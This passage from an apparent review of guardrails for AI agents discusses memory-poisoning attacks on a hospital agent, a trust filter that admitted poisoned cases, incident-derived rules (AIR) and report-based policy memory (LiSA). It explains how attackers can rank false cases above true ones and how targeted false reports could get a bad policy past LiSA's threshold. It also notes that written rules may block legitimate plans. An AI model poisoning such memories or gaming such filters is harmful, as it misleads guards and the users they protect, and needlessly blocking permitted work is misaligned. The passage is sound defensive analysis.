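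Llama's 0% is harder to explain. Sunil and colleagues suggest that the model followed the pattern of the correct examples, four initial ones plus others that accumulated during the run. However, their description of the set-up lists six initial cases, two of them about the same patient. They also cleared the memory between attacks in the empty condition but apparently not in the other, so the conditions differed in more than the initial examples. For Llama, they use "injection success" to mean that the agent accepted the false case into memory, which happened in nearly every trial. This doesn't show whether the false cases later appeared in Llama's prompt, so the model may have resisted them or never seen them.

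The experiment was also very small. It used one pair of patients, one final question and 50 wordings of the false claim, and it tested only two models, both already old by 2026. The correct cases were benign exemplars, since none showed an attack, so the experiment did not measure what defensive exemplars would add.

Sunil and colleagues argue that real hospital systems would be safer because they hold millions of records. That depends on which records resemble the question. A patient whom staff ask about every day would have many similar correct cases in memory, but a new patient might have none, however large the memory was. An attacker could also get false cases ranked above correct ones by making them resemble the expected question more closely. If the agent retrieved only three cases, most or all of them would then be false.

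### Deciding what to store

The obvious precaution is to check each case before storing it. Sunil and colleagues built a filter that gives every case a trust score from 0 to 1, based partly on a model's judgement of whether the answer is safe and relevant. They tested it against 101 attack queries with two models.

With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 cases it evaluated, leaving the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, each with a perfect score of 1.0. Of those 82, 54 were false cases planted by the attack, so about two-thirds of the examples available to an agent using this memory would have been poisoned. A second filter at retrieval relied on the same scores and would have let everything through.

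The filter failed because it measured how confident the model was, and the model was confident about well-written false claims. Sunil and colleagues suggest checking claims against a source the attacker can't change, such as the hospital's database. This could be difficult for an agent that operates web pages, because no database records whether a pop-up was genuine. An agent that fell for a fake pop-up might store the episode as a success and later retrieve it as an example to follow.

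A developer can avoid this risk by keeping the examples in a store that the agent can read but not change, and adding new ones only after a person has reviewed them. The agent then learns more slowly, but an attacker has to get the reviewer to approve a malicious example.

### Rules written after an incident

An agent can also store a rule that summarises a case instead of the case itself. In *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), agents write such rules after something goes wrong. The operator first describes the incidents to watch for, such as a sensitive file ending up in an unprotected folder. After each relevant step, the agent checks whether one of these incidents has occurred. If so, it repairs the damage where possible, ends the task and writes a rule to prevent a repeat, for example by blocking plans to copy system files into user folders. The system then checks every later plan against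 its rules before the agent acts.

Xiao and colleagues ran three kinds of agent, all using GPT-5, through three rounds of tasks. The agents had no rules in the first round and could add or refine them as incidents occurred.

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Simulated household | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
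| Computer-use | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The fall is impressive, but the agents appear to have faced the same tasks in every round, so it probably shows mainly that the rules prevented repeats of the incidents that produced them. The rules did generalise somewhat, since nine of them dealt with the code agent's 60 incidents and each must have covered several tasks. But Xiao and colleagues describe all the tasks as coming from the same distribution of risks, and they did not test the rules on a new category of attack. They note that a qualitatively different risk usually needs a new description. Without one, an incident might go undetected, and the agent would then write no rule for it.

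The three rounds also can't show whether the rules are too strict, because an agent that blocked every risky-looking plan would have no incidents. AIR raised no false alarms in a separate test on 85 safe tasks, but that test counted only tasks mistaken for incidents, not legitimate plans blocked by the rules the agents had written. Checking for incidents made safe tasks take about 40% longer.

### Why reusing past cases can be brittle

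*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) argues that memory is riskier in a guard than in an agent that only completes tasks. A badly chosen memory usually makes an ordinary agent's answer worse, but it can lead a guard to leak private data or approve a harmful action. The right decision also depends on local norms, so two very similar cases can need opposite answers, and a search for similar cases could easily return the wrong one. For instance, colleagues may share information for routine coordination, but not a client's insurance details without a clear need.

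LiSA leaves the guard model unchanged and uses mistakes reported by users to update a memory of written policies. It turns these reports into broad policies, each of which recommends allowing or refusing something. Where similar cases have opposite labels, it adds narrower rules to distinguish them. It withholds each broad policy from the guard until there is enough evidence for it.

For that last step, LiSA counts how many times a policy has proved right (s) and wrong (c). If every level of reliability is equally likely at the start, the policy's reliability given these counts follows the distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + c). LiSA takes a low quantile of this distribution as its confidence in the policy, which gives a cautious estimate of how often the policy will be right.

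For example, if confidence is the 5% quantile and the threshold is 0.7, a policy that has been right once and never wrong has a confidence of only 0.22, so the guard does not receive it. After ten correct uses and no errors, its confidence is 0.76 and the guard can use it. The developer can set a higher threshold for policies that allow an action than for those that refuse one. Kim and colleagues criticise AGrail for having no such calculation.

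According to Kim and colleagues, LiSA outperformed other memory-based methods on two benchmarks of privacy decisions and one of harmful requests to agents. The narrower rules brought the largest improvements. LiSA also remained robust when 20% of the user reports had the wrong label. Their main claims are about scarce reports, wrong reports, borderline cases and speed. They do not claim that policies learned from one category of attack protect against another.

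Resisting random wrong reports is also different from resisting an attacker, because random errors tend to cancel out, while an attacker could aim every false report at one policy. With the illustrative threshold of 0.7, eight consistent reports would be enough to get a false policy shown to the guard.

### Rules compared with examples

A rule is short, and a person can read it and see what it forbids, but it is hard to write at the right level of generality. When Xiao and colleagues had a language model write the incident descriptions, some were too narrow, such as one about putting a metal fork in a microwave, which would miss other dangerous objects. Others were too broad, such as a warning that a microwave may cause a fire, which could raise false alarms.

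An example avoids that choice because the model determines how far the lesson extends. It also preserves details that a rule would leave out, such as what the page looked like and what the agent did next. But the model may learn the wrong lesson, and a developer can't easily tell what it has learned. Examples also take up more of the prompt than rules do. GuardAgent's examples averaged about 300 words for the hospital tasks and 500 for the web tasks, without screenshots.

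A false example does harm only when the system retrieves it, whereas a false rule applies to every plan that matches it. But reviewers can spot a false rule more easily because there are far fewer rules to read (the code agent in AIR finished with nine).

None of these studies compared rules and examples made from the same incidents on the same agent, so there is no direct evidence about which protects better. The two can also work together. GuardAgent's prompt contained written rules, and its examples showed the model how to apply them.
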